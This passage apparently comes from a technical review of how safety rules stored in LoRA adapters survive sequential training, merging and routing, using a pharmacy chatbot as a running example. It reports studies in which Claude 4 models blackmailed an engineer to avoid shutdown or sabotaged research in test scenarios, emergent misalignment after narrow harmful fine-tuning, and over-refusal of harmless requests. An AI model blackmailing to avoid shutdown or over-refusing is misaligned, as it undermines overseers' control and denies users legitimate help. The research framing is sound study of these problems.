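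Different abilities also seem to need different protected directions. In a test with DPO alone, averaging the helpfulness and truthfulness examples into one direction gave an IFEval score of 61.0, compared with 63.4 for two separate directions. A developer with twenty rules may therefore be unable to protect them all with one "safety" direction.

Alssum and colleagues also tested A-GEM, which projects the new gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient on stored safety examples. With clean training data, A-GEM kept attack success below 2 percent, about as well as replay. When 10 percent of the data was harmful, attack success rose to between 7 and 17 percent, probably because the harmful examples directly contradicted the earlier safety training.

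### Running out of directions

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether a chat model's built-in safety survives training on up to five ordinary tasks in sequence. The method uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions of change in the adapter's weights most affect safe behavior. It projects new training updates away from those directions and re-estimates the directions after each task. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to the safety examples and trains on them again if refusals drop too far. Each task starts with newly initialized rank-16 LoRA matrices, so the experiment isn't quite a test of one adapter trained repeatedly.

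The safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Before | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

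Refusals make up only a third of the score, so losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33 points. Ordinary LoRA lost 48 points over the first three tasks, so truthfulness or bias must have worsened too. This may be why mixing in safety data worked much less well than it did for Alssum and colleagues, who measured only whether harmful requests succeeded. SafeAnchor's monitor measures only refusals, so it can miss declines in truthfulness or bias. It triggered replay in only 3 of 15 adaptations, although the overall score ended about 7 percent below its starting value after three tasks.

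O-LoRA scored 48.7 after three tasks, hardly better than ordinary LoRA. This is a poor test of O-LoRA, however, because the method protects what earlier adapters learned, while the chat model's safety was in the original weights.

SafeAnchor's projection also reduced learning on the new tasks. With strict projection and none of the other safeguards, the safety score was 79.6 after three tasks, but the average score on the new tasks was 58.3, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Since the model started at 38.2, its improvement was about 18 percent smaller than with ordinary LoRA. Relaxing the projection in layers that matter less to safety raised the average on the new tasks to 60.8 and, surprisingly, also raised the safety score to 82.4.

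Strict orthogonality eventually leaves no directions for new rules. How soon that happens depends on what must be orthogonal, as these calculations for a 4096 by 4096 matrix show. They assume that every rule needs entirely new directions.

| What has to be orthogonal | Directions available | Directions per rule | Most rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one rank-16 adapter | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| A new rank-16 adapter for each rule | 4,096 | 16 | 256 |
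| Changes to one rank-16 adapter's numbers | 131,072 | 8 | 16,384 |

The eight directions in the last row are close to the number SafeAnchor protected in each matrix. Despite the figure of 16,384, the rank still limits that matrix to 16 independent output directions. Learning will also suffer long before the directions run out if the new rule needs ones that earlier rules occupy. Guo and colleagues saw no sign of directions running out after five tasks, but those were ordinary tasks and a milder test than twenty safety rules that may rely on similar features.

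### One safety rule after another

In the sequential experiments above that involve safety, safety training comes either before or after training on ordinary skills. None trains two safety rules in sequence and then tests both. An experiment that patches a model against toxicity and then against bias comes closer, but it keeps the patches as separate modules.

Two safety rules could interfere with each other less than safety and mathematics do, or more. If both rules end in a refusal, their gradients are likely to point in similar directions, so training the second would reinforce the first, but it might also make the model refuse requests that neither rule covers. If the rules have similar triggers but need different responses, such as a referral and an identity check, they may conflict as the harmful examples did with safety training.

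The choice of remedy could also matter more. Strict projection would keep a second refusal rule from using the refusal direction that the first one occupies, even though sharing it would do no harm. A-GEM would allow the sharing because it alters the update only when the gradients conflict. Replay would allow it too, and the replayed examples could include near misses for both rules.

The pharmacy could test for forgetting by training one rank-16 adapter on the medical, privacy and refund rules in sequence and checking all three after each stage. For comparison, it would train a second rank-16 adapter on the same examples, with all three rules mixed together. If only the sequential adapter fails, the cause is forgetting, and replay is the natural remedy. If both fail, replay is unlikely to be enough, and the developer should check the rank, the training examples and whether the rules conflict.

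## Whether stored constraints hold outside their training cases

A rule can survive every later round of training and still fail on requests unlike its training examples. It may hold only for familiar wordings and settings, or it may spread to requests the developer never meant it to cover. An average score can hide both failures.

Suppose the pharmacy trains two adapters on its medical rule and tests each on the same 100 messages. These are the numbers of correct responses:

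| Messages | Adapter A | Adapter B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dose questions worded like the training examples | 40 | 40 |
| 20 dose questions in unfamiliar wording | 6 | 20 |
| 20 near misses, such as questions about stock | 20 | 6 |
| 20 unrelated requests | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 86 |

Both adapters score 86 percent overall, but they fail on different questions. Adapter A misses most dose questions worded like "Can my son have half of one of these?", while adapter B sends most people who ask about tablet strengths to a pharmacist. A compliance score that counts only requests within the rule's scope is even more misleading. Adapter A scores 77 percent on the 60 dose questions and adapter B scores 100, so the pharmacy would pick adapter B despite its errors on stock questions. If all the dose questions used familiar wording, both adapters would score 100 percent on this score.

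### Training close to the test

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without software tools. That training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but in these scenarios Claude was acting on its own and using tools.

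The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of data. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Approximate tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which Claude behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
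| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Every example in the first set showed the right action in a situation very like the test, but training on them reduced misbehavior by only about a third. Adding the reasons for those actions helped much more. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, yet this data worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text.

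Training on cases similar to the test also did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on one of them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

The last step in preparing the advice conversations was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, so the advice conversations were not enough by themselves.

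Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a similar approach. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But after reasoning training, both copies did about equally well on most chat tests, and on tasks where the model acts on its own, they did no better or worse on average than a model trained on neither set. It isn't clear why the two companies' results differ, since they used different models, documents and later training. The reason may be that Anthropic's documents explained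 the principles its model should follow, while OpenAI's mostly depicted choices in particular scenarios.

However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Neither Lindsey nor Kutasov and colleagues attribute their findings to low-rank updates, so the findings can't show whether a small adapter makes a rule more brittle. They do suggest that whether a lesson carries over to new situations can depend largely on the training data.

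This is a reason for the pharmacy to include explanations in its training examples, for example that a safe dose depends on the customer's age and other medicines. The examples could also cover other settings, such as drafting an email to a customer. Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement just by adding descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to chat-based safety training. It isn't clear how well explanations would work in a rank-16 adapter.

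### Applying new rules at rank 16

*Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests low-rank updates more directly, using arithmetic rules for which a program can check every answer. Each question gives the model a rule, such as "take the smaller of x + y and y × z", and one or more records with values for x, y and z. The model might have to say whether the result is positive, or pick the record with the lowest result.

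One experiment tests whether the skill of applying rules carries over to new rules that behave differently from those in training. Rank-16 adapters for Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, were trained on sets of eight rules and then tested on the new ones. The prompt states the rule every time, so the adapter doesn't have to store it.

They also tested joint reliability with four questions, which pair each of two rules with each of two sets of records. Changing either the rule or the records changes the right answer, so a model that consistently ignores one of them can't get all four right.

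| Test | Accuracy | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, new rules | 38.1% | 0% |
| With adapter, new rules | 57.1% | 9.6% |
| With adapter, training rules and new records | 75.4% | 35.9% |

Some of what the adapter learned transferred to new rules, but its accuracy was 18 points lower on those than on the rules it was trained on. Even on the trained rules, it seldom answered all four questions correctly.

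Most of the low joint reliability came from ordinary errors adding up. On another set of new rules, the adapted model got 53.1 percent of the individual questions right and all four right 13.2 percent of the time. Raising 53.1 percent to the fourth power, which gives 8 percent, ignores differences in difficulty between tasks, so Lai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by shuffling the model's answers among similar questions, which kept its individual accuracy the same. The shuffled answers were all correct 12.2 percent of the time on average, close to the real figure. The exception was picking the record with the highest result, where the model got all four right 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent after shuffling.

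The adapter helped most when a new rule resembled one from training. For each new rule, the researchers found the training rule that most often gives the same answers. Accuracy rose by 28 points for new rules with the closest matches and by 11 points for those with the most distant. On individual questions where the new rule and its closest training rule had the same answer, accuracy rose by about 30 points with one set of training rules and 28 with the other. Where the answers differed, it fell by 2 points with the first set and rose by 13 with the second.

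The adapter may therefore have carried over some answers from familiar rules. This would be a problem for rules of conduct with similar triggers but opposite requirements, like the pharmacy's rules on delivery dates and addresses.

Lai and colleagues also rewrote the questions in two other formats without changing their meaning. The adapted model stayed ahead of the original overall, but one format reduced its lead. On every task except yes-or-no decisions, the rewrites lowered the adapted model's accuracy, while the original model's stayed the same or improved. Part of what the adapter had learned must therefore have depended on the format of its training questions. All these adapters had the same rank, so we can't tell whether a higher rank would have done better or worse.

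### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also affect behavior far outside the training cases. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. About 20 percent of its responses to questions unrelated to code were misaligned. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with a rank-32 adapter on an open 32-billion-parameter coding model, at a rate of 4.7 percent.

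In a larger study, Domingues and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. To test only new situations, they left out prompts on the same subject as the training data, such as requests for malware when a model had been trained on insecure code.

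For 12 of the datasets, a second adapter trained on the same prompts with good answers caused almost no misalignment, so the harmful answers must be responsible, not the subject or the format. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so a developer can't tell from that rate alone which behaviors changed.

Very small updates can also cause this spread. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that produced it with a single rank-one adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this on Qwen2.5-14B with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Both a single rank-one adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model made it misaligned on ordinary questions, but scores on StrongREJECT's harmful requests hardly changed. A developer who checks a new adapter only with harmful requests could therefore miss this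 damage.

Rao and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment by training on safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 examples, and more training on risky advice didn't make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent quick recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. A safety fix can look durable because of a superficial feature of its training data. The pharmacy could have the same problem if all its referrals were one line long and all its other answers were a paragraph.

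The original model also influences where the effects appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spread unevenly across test questions. The model's internal states on those questions before the narrow training predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

All of these experiments used harmful training data, so their rates don't apply to safety rules. They do show that an adapter with few parameters can affect behavior far outside the subject of its training. Developers sometimes want this, as with Anthropic's advice data. A general disposition such as honesty should spread as widely as possible, unlike a specific rule such as a 30-day refund limit.

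### Comparing ranks on the same data

Most of these experiments used only one rank or changed other settings along with the rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the rank while keeping the data and learning rate fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then collected 800 answers at each rank to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

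| Rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

At higher ranks, the training affected the model's behavior on other subjects less, and the model tended to learn insecure coding somewhat better. Full fine-tuning on the same data resulted in about 0.3 percent misalignment, averaged over four runs.

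Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter doesn't have enough freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. In their view, training can more easily strengthen the model's existing general tendency toward bad behavior, which also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Consistent with this, the rank-32 updates for insecure code were 3.7 times as concentrated on the internal direction linked to misalignment as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the difference disappeared when they used a version of that direction built without their test data.

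If the explanation is right, a rank-one adapter for the medical rule might make the model more cautious about everything, because strengthening its existing caution is easier than learning the rule's limits. A higher rank would leave more room to learn those limits, but also more room to damage other abilities, as excess rank in refusal training damaged reasoning.

The rank effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because each row comes from one training run and results varied a lot between runs. At rank 32, one of five runs produced almost no misalignment (0.12 percent), so the drop from rank 8 to rank 32 could easily be due to chance. The gap between rank 1 and rank 64 is better supported, because it also appeared at a higher learning rate. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing.

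Higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to how far the training went, not to rank alone. They found no such trend in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank.

Changing the data made a bigger difference than changing the rank. These are the rates of misaligned answers for the chat version of the same 32B model, each from one run. (The rank-32 figure for insecure code differs slightly from the one above because a judge model scored the same answers twice.)

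| Training data | Rank-32 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Misalignment from training on bad medical advice spread widely under both methods, so the spread doesn't require a low rank. At rank 32, replacing the bad advice with good advice reduced misalignment about a hundredfold, while in the insecure-code experiment, raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced it eightfold.

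Drake and Eberstadt also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. Training then puts less pressure on the model to behave that way when it isn't asked to. The method reduced misalignment caused by training on insecure code from 4.8 percent to zero without changing the rank.

There is less evidence on whether a low rank makes rules too narrow. The closest comparison is the experiment by Xu and colleagues on the rule 3x + 5y + 7. Rank one did worst on new cases, but raising the rank from 4 to 16 didn't help. A very low rank can therefore limit generalization, but at higher ranks it seems better to try changing the data or the training method first.

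### Refusing harmless requests

Safety rules probably overreach most often through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers have rarely measured it after low-rank safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for it, and Mou and colleagues often found it after full fine-tuning, which suggests that a small rank isn't the cause.

Alssum and colleagues compared two methods at rank 8. When the new training data were partly harmful, replaying stored refusals led to far more over-refusal than matching the old model's internal states did. Since the rank was the same, the training method and the replayed examples must account for the difference.

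None of these experiments measures over-refusal at several ranks on the same data. Until someone does, a developer whose adapter refuses too much has more reason to add near misses to the training data than to change the rank. The pharmacy should keep some of its near misses out of training and use them to test the adapter.

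## Safety patches kept as separate modules

A developer can put each correction in its own small module, called a safety patch, instead of retraining one adapter for every new rule. Training a second patch doesn't change the first one's weights. The pharmacy could ship its medical rule in January, its privacy rule in March and its refund rule in June as separate files, and withdraw any rule by deleting its file. But customers talk to a single model, so the patches still have to work together. The developer can merge them into one set of weights, stack them so that all are active at once, or route each request to the patch it needs.

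### Adding, averaging and stacking

Suppose N patches make the changes ΔW₁ to ΔW_N to the same weight matrix W. The simplest merge is a weighted sum:

W′ = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λ_NΔW_N

Setting every λ to 1 adds the patches, and setting every λ to 1/N averages them.

For LoRA adapters, stacking gives the same result as adding. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Merging LoRAs Like Playing LEGO*, place the B matrices side by side and the A matrices one below another:

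[B₁, B₂, …, B_N] × [A₁; A₂; …; A_N] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_NA_N

Twenty rank-16 patches make one rank-320 adapter because their ranks add up. Each patch keeps its own output directions, while rules in a single rank-16 adapter have to share them.

Adding keeps every intended change at full strength, but it also adds up the side effects. Suppose each of 20 patches pushes requests in its scope with strength 1, and also pushes an unrelated request with strength 0.05. As with rules inside one update, these pushes add up faster if the patches share a response than if their responses are perpendicular:

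| Combination | Intended change | Unrelated request, perpendicular responses | Unrelated request, shared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 patches added | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 20 patches averaged | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Averaging 20 patches divides both their intended effects and their side effects by 20, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Averaging helps only if the model responds to strong pushes but not weak ones, and the ratio of strong to weak falls as patches accumulate. With one patch, a request in scope gets 20 times the push of an unrelated one. With 20 patches that share a response, before averaging, a request in scope gets a push of 1.95 (1 from its own patch and 0.05 from each of the other 19), while an unrelated one gets 1 (0.05 from each of the 20).

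Some merging software averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which causes a further problem. The product of the two averages is

(1/N²) Σ BᵢAⱼ, summed over all pairs i and j

When three patches are merged by averaging their A and B matrices separately, each patch's own term shrinks to a ninth of its original size. Six of the nine resulting terms pair one patch's A with another's B, so a question about a dose could partly trigger an identity check. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect by averaging an adapter with a copy of itself whose rank-one pieces they had shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change what an adapter does, but after averaging, the mean score on seven language tasks fell from 69.7 to 65.2 percent, and the score on one of them fell from 77.3 to 60.4 percent.

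### What merging costs

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues started from a single adapter and trained an extra rank-one piece for each of two language tasks. With the matching piece attached for each task, the model averaged 86.7 percent across the two. Averaging the two pieces into one reduced the score to 55.5 percent, while stacking them gave 81.3 percent. Even these small additions needed separate directions, and they still interfered slightly when stacked.

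Zhao and colleagues also merged seven complete adapters, each trained on a different language task. These are average scores over the seven tasks, for two sizes of Llama 2:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own adapter | 69.7% | 81.8% |
| Averaging A and B separately | 49.4% | 51.9% |
| Averaging the adapters' outputs | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| TIES | 59.3% | 72.7% |
| LoRA-LEGO | 65.1% | 72.8% |

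TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant sign for each number and averages only the values with that sign. LoRA-LEGO, which Zhao and colleagues propose, splits the adapters into rank-one pieces, groups similar pieces and replaces each group with its average. By default, the merged adapter has only twice the rank of one original adapter. LoRA-LEGO was clearly the best merge on the smaller model, but on the larger one it did no better than averaging the outputs. Every method scored several points lower than using the right adapter.

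Back and colleagues compared merging methods on adapters that each stored one research paper. A plain sum of three adapters did far worse than the other methods, and scaling the sum down to an average recovered most of the lost performance. They conclude that the sum failed mainly because it changed the model too much, rather than because of its higher rank. This is compatible with the success of stacking in the two-task experiment, where each task added only one rank-one piece to a shared adapter.

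The researchers also measured how merging affected answer quality when every merged adapter was relevant. The questions came from one to five papers, and the researchers used TIES to merge exactly the adapters for those papers. Answer quality was highest with one adapter and fell with each one they added. These adapters held detailed facts, which merging may degrade more than it would a shared tendency to refuse.

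Adding patches can also damage abilities unrelated to any of them. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters to a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The adapters covered mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine.

| Test | Original model | Adapters added | Adapters added at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
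| Programming (HumanEval) | 62.8% | 44.5% | 56.1% |

Half strength restored the mathematics score, but the adapters may not have kept their intended effects. None of them improved GSM8K when used alone, so a merge could score well on that test simply by changing the model little. The mathematics adapter also changed the model's weights far more than the others did, with a total magnitude of 16.6 compared with 1.1 to 1.7, so it had most of the influence in an equally weighted merge. In a search over separate merge weights for each adapter, the best setting for GSM8K subtracted half of the mathematics adapter.

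### Why separately computed changes don't add up

Training a patch corrects for overlap among its own examples but not for overlap with another patch's examples. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) isolated this problem by dividing 5,000 factual edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties. Each party computed its 500 edits with AlphaEdit, and a server then merged the results.

| How the edits were combined | Edits that succeeded | Neighboring facts unchanged |
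|---|---|---|
| All computed together | 97.1% | 64.4% |
| Average of the ten changes | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| Sum at half strength | 55.2% | – |
| Sum | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Merged with shared key statistics | 94.7% | 66.4% |

Averaging preserved the most neighboring facts because it barely made the edits. No common scaling factor tested brought edit success above 56 percent, although the same 5,000 edits worked well when AlphaEdit computed them together.

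The last row uses a formula that accounts for the overlap. Each party sends its change Δᵢ along with a matrix Sᵢ that summarizes its keys, and the server computes

Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(Sᵢ + βI)] (Σ Sᵢ + βI)⁻¹

where β is a small constant. Multiplying by Sᵢ + βI removes the correction that each party made for its own keys, and the last factor applies a single correction for everyone's. If every party computes its keys from the same state of the model, the result is exactly what AlphaEdit would have produced from all the edits together. The small remaining loss arises mainly because edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones.

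LoRA training has no one-step formula like AlphaEdit's, so this repair doesn't apply directly. The closest equivalent for two safety patches is to retrain on both sets of examples.

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a merge that tries to prevent overlap between adapters without retraining. The merge randomly assigns each of a layer's output numbers to at most one adapter, so the adapters' outputs are always perpendicular. It then scales up the surviving outputs to keep each adapter's average effect the same. With 20 equal adapters, each keeps about 5 percent of its output numbers, and those are multiplied by 20. For any single number, the random error this introduces is typically about √19, or 4.4, times the intended value. Later layers can also mix outputs that are perpendicular in one layer, so two patches could still interfere there.

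### How much weight a safety patch needs

The effect of a patch may not grow in proportion to its weight in a merge. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, trained one adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat on 30 examples of absolute obedience, which made the model answer many harmful requests. They trained a second adapter on a few dozen refusals at most, then combined the two:

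ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safety

The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the model's answers to harmful requests the worst of five harmfulness ratings.

| Weight of the safety adapter (λ) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful rating | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

The safety adapter did almost nothing at a weight of 0.1. At 0.4 it nearly eliminated the worst answers and the model kept its MMLU score, but the model also refused harmless requests that sounded harmful. Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.3 a better balance, although a third of the answers still got the worst rating there.

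Part of the improvement probably came from weakening the obedience adapter, whose weight fell from 1 to 0.6 as the safety adapter's weight rose. The original chat model already refused harmful requests, so weakening the obedience adapter might have restored some of that safety without any patch.

The sharp change between weights of 0.3 and 0.4 is still a reason to avoid averaging many patches. Averaging 20 patches gives each a weight of 0.05. If other patches respond to weight as this one did, a rule whose response no other patch shares would have no noticeable effect. Patches that share a refusal might reinforce one another enough to work, but together they would also be more likely to refuse too much.

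### Choosing a patch for each request

Routing avoids these problems by activating only the patch that a request needs. Back and colleagues tested its potential with 64,000 tokens of names and phone numbers. They trained one rank-32 adapter on the whole list and eight rank-4 adapters on an eighth each, so both versions had the same number of parameters. With a perfect router, the eight small adapters remembered the list well, while the large one failed to learn much of it. (The perfect router also did some of the work, because it supplied the information about which eighth of the list held the answer.)

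Real routers lost much of this advantage. In the experiment with one adapter per research paper, Back and colleagues chose the adapter by comparing the question with the text of each paper. The model did worse this way than with a single adapter trained on all the papers. When they merged the three most likely adapters with TIES, it did about as well as with the single adapter.

The pattern was similar on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long articles. Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0 percent of the questions correctly without an adapter and 42.4 percent with one adapter for the whole article. When each passage had its own adapter, activating the best match gave 37.8 percent and merging the top three gave 42.4 percent. Three other routers, which used the model's processing of the question's tokens, did slightly worse. Merging a few candidates helps when the router may be wrong, but it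 reduces quality when the router's first choice is right.

A routing error can do more harm with safety rules than with phone numbers, because the request then reaches the model without the safeguard. The router has to recognize "Can my son have half of one of these?" as a medical question, which is the same problem of scope that a single adapter faces. If the router recognizes 95 percent of dose questions, the patch works on 98 percent of those, and the unpatched model never follows the rule, then the rule holds for about 93 percent of dose questions. A message that asks about both a dose and an address needs two patches, so the developer still has to combine them.

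*LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das et al., 2025) combines routing with merging. The system passes each input through the model once with all 260 adapters attached and measures how strongly each adapter responds in the last layer. One version scores adapter i by the length of its output, sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢh‖, where h is the layer's input. The system keeps the 20 highest-scoring adapters and weights each by its share of their total score.

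This version requires no training data for the router. Lee and colleagues report gains of up to 3.6 percent over methods that need such data, but the results vary by task. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 27.3 percent without adapters and 38.3 percent with this version. A simpler method, which picks 20 adapters by text similarity and weights them equally, reached 42.5 percent.

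Merging 20 adapters can help even though Back and colleagues saw a decline with only two. The likely reason is that many of the 260 adapters teach overlapping skills, such as answering in the expected format, while each research paper's facts are in just one adapter. Safety patches with distinct responses are more like the research-paper adapters. Under this weighting, the one relevant patch would share a total weight of 1 with 19 others. Selecting by strength of response could also favor patches merely because they are large or respond too strongly to harmless requests.

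### Two safety patches on one model

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, come closest to testing how separate safety fixes combine. They make each patch with prompt tuning rather than LoRA, as a prefix of 50 learned vectors in front of the user's prompt. They first train the prefix to imitate a safer model's answers, then use DPO to favor those answers over the original model's.

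One patch for Llama-2-7B targeted toxic language and another targeted gender bias, and the experiments tested several ways of getting both effects. The toxicity test used 120 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with 25 responses to each. The toxic rate is presumably the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic response. The bias score measures explicitly gendered language on 144 prompts about professions, and lower is better.

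| Configuration | Toxic rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 0.70 |
| Bias patch alone | 0% | 0.01 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| Bias patch stacked on toxicity patch, with replay | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then bias, with replay | 58% | 0.03 |
| The same, without replay | 58% | 0.09 |

Arif and colleagues don't count the bias patch's apparent success on both problems as a real improvement, because the quality of its text deteriorated sharply on the toxicity prompts. Averaging eliminated the toxicity patch's benefit and nearly all of the bias patch's. This isn't very surprising, since nothing in training makes the vectors at the same position in two prefixes serve similar purposes.

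Arif and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that "simple concatenation" can combine specialized patches into one that handles several risks. They froze the toxicity patch and trained the bias patch with it in place, using training data in which half the examples concerned toxicity. Even with these advantages, the toxic rate rose from 43 to 83 percent. Two patches trained separately by different teams would probably do worse when combined.

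Training a single patch on one problem and then the other worked better than stacking separate patches, and Arif and colleagues recommend doing it with replay. Replay lowered the bias score and made the text more fluent, halving perplexity on the toxicity prompts from 15.5 to 7.5, but the toxic rate was 58 percent with or without it. They did not report training on both problems from the start, which is the comparison a developer most needs.

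For toxicity alone, they also compared the prefix with LoRA:

| Method | Trained parameters | Reduction in toxicity | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 69% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69% | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73% | 24% |

Rank one worked nearly as well as rank 16, as in the refusal experiments. A developer can avoid LoRA's extra running time by adding BA to the original weights before running the model, but the patch is then harder to switch on and off for individual requests. The comparison covers a single risk, so it can't show whether two LoRA patches would combine better than two prefixes did. LoRA patches have a well-defined sum, but results from merging ordinary LoRA adapters give little reason to expect the sum to be harmless.

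### Rules that depend on one another

Some requests need two rules in sequence. When a customer asks "Can I still return this?", the pharmacy's model must first check the customer's identity, then look up the delivery date and apply the 30-day limit. If the privacy and refund rules are in separate patches, the model has to combine the behaviors learned from each.

Chen and colleagues argue that merged or routed LoRA adapters are bad at combining what each adapter learned. They gave a proof for a one-layer model and tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and the other learned where those spouses lived. The test asked where a person's spouse lived, which required both facts. They then added worked examples of this two-step reasoning, about fictional people, to the adapters' training data.

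| Worked examples in the training data | Correct answers across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0–8.8% |
| In the first adapter only | 8.8–12.7% |
| In the second adapter only | 10.8–35.3% |
| In both adapters | 73.5–95.1% |
| In both, but with other pairs of relations | 43.1–92.2% |

The adapters could therefore work together, but only after both had been trained on the combination. For the pharmacy, this would mean training both patches on examples of identity checks followed by refund decisions, so whoever builds the first patch has to know what the second will do.

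Combining adapters also hurt a mathematics model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68 percent of a set of harder word problems without adapters, 34 percent with the average of two adapters trained on easier versions, and 27 percent with routing. Chen and colleagues suspect that the adapters' plain-language solutions didn't suit a model built to solve problems with code. If so, each adapter might have hurt the model even on its own.

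Chen and colleagues want researchers to stop inventing merging methods until they understand when merging works. They object that nobody has shown that LoRA-LEGO, or LoRI with its separate entries for each task, enables this kind of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that LoRA-LEGO did better than other merges on sentence-inference questions outside its training data, but this doesn't contradict the objection because at least two of the seven adapters had already learned very similar tasks. Chen and colleagues also argue that an earlier success at stacking adapters to solve mathematics problems was limited, because its test mostly changed the numbers in familiar problems and the method needed extra data from the target task to set the adapters' weights.

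Aharon and colleagues argue that defective adapters can make merging methods look more different than they are. Their own method, which makes the adapters' changes perpendicular to one another, beat plain addition by only about 2 points on GSM8K, while removing defective adapters improved the result by 11 points. A developer should therefore check the patches for defects before looking for a better way to merge them.

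### What to release and test

Twenty patches that customers can switch on and off independently allow 1,048,576 possible sets, including 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If testing a set takes ten minutes, testing all the pairs would take about 32 hours and testing all the sets would take about 20 years.

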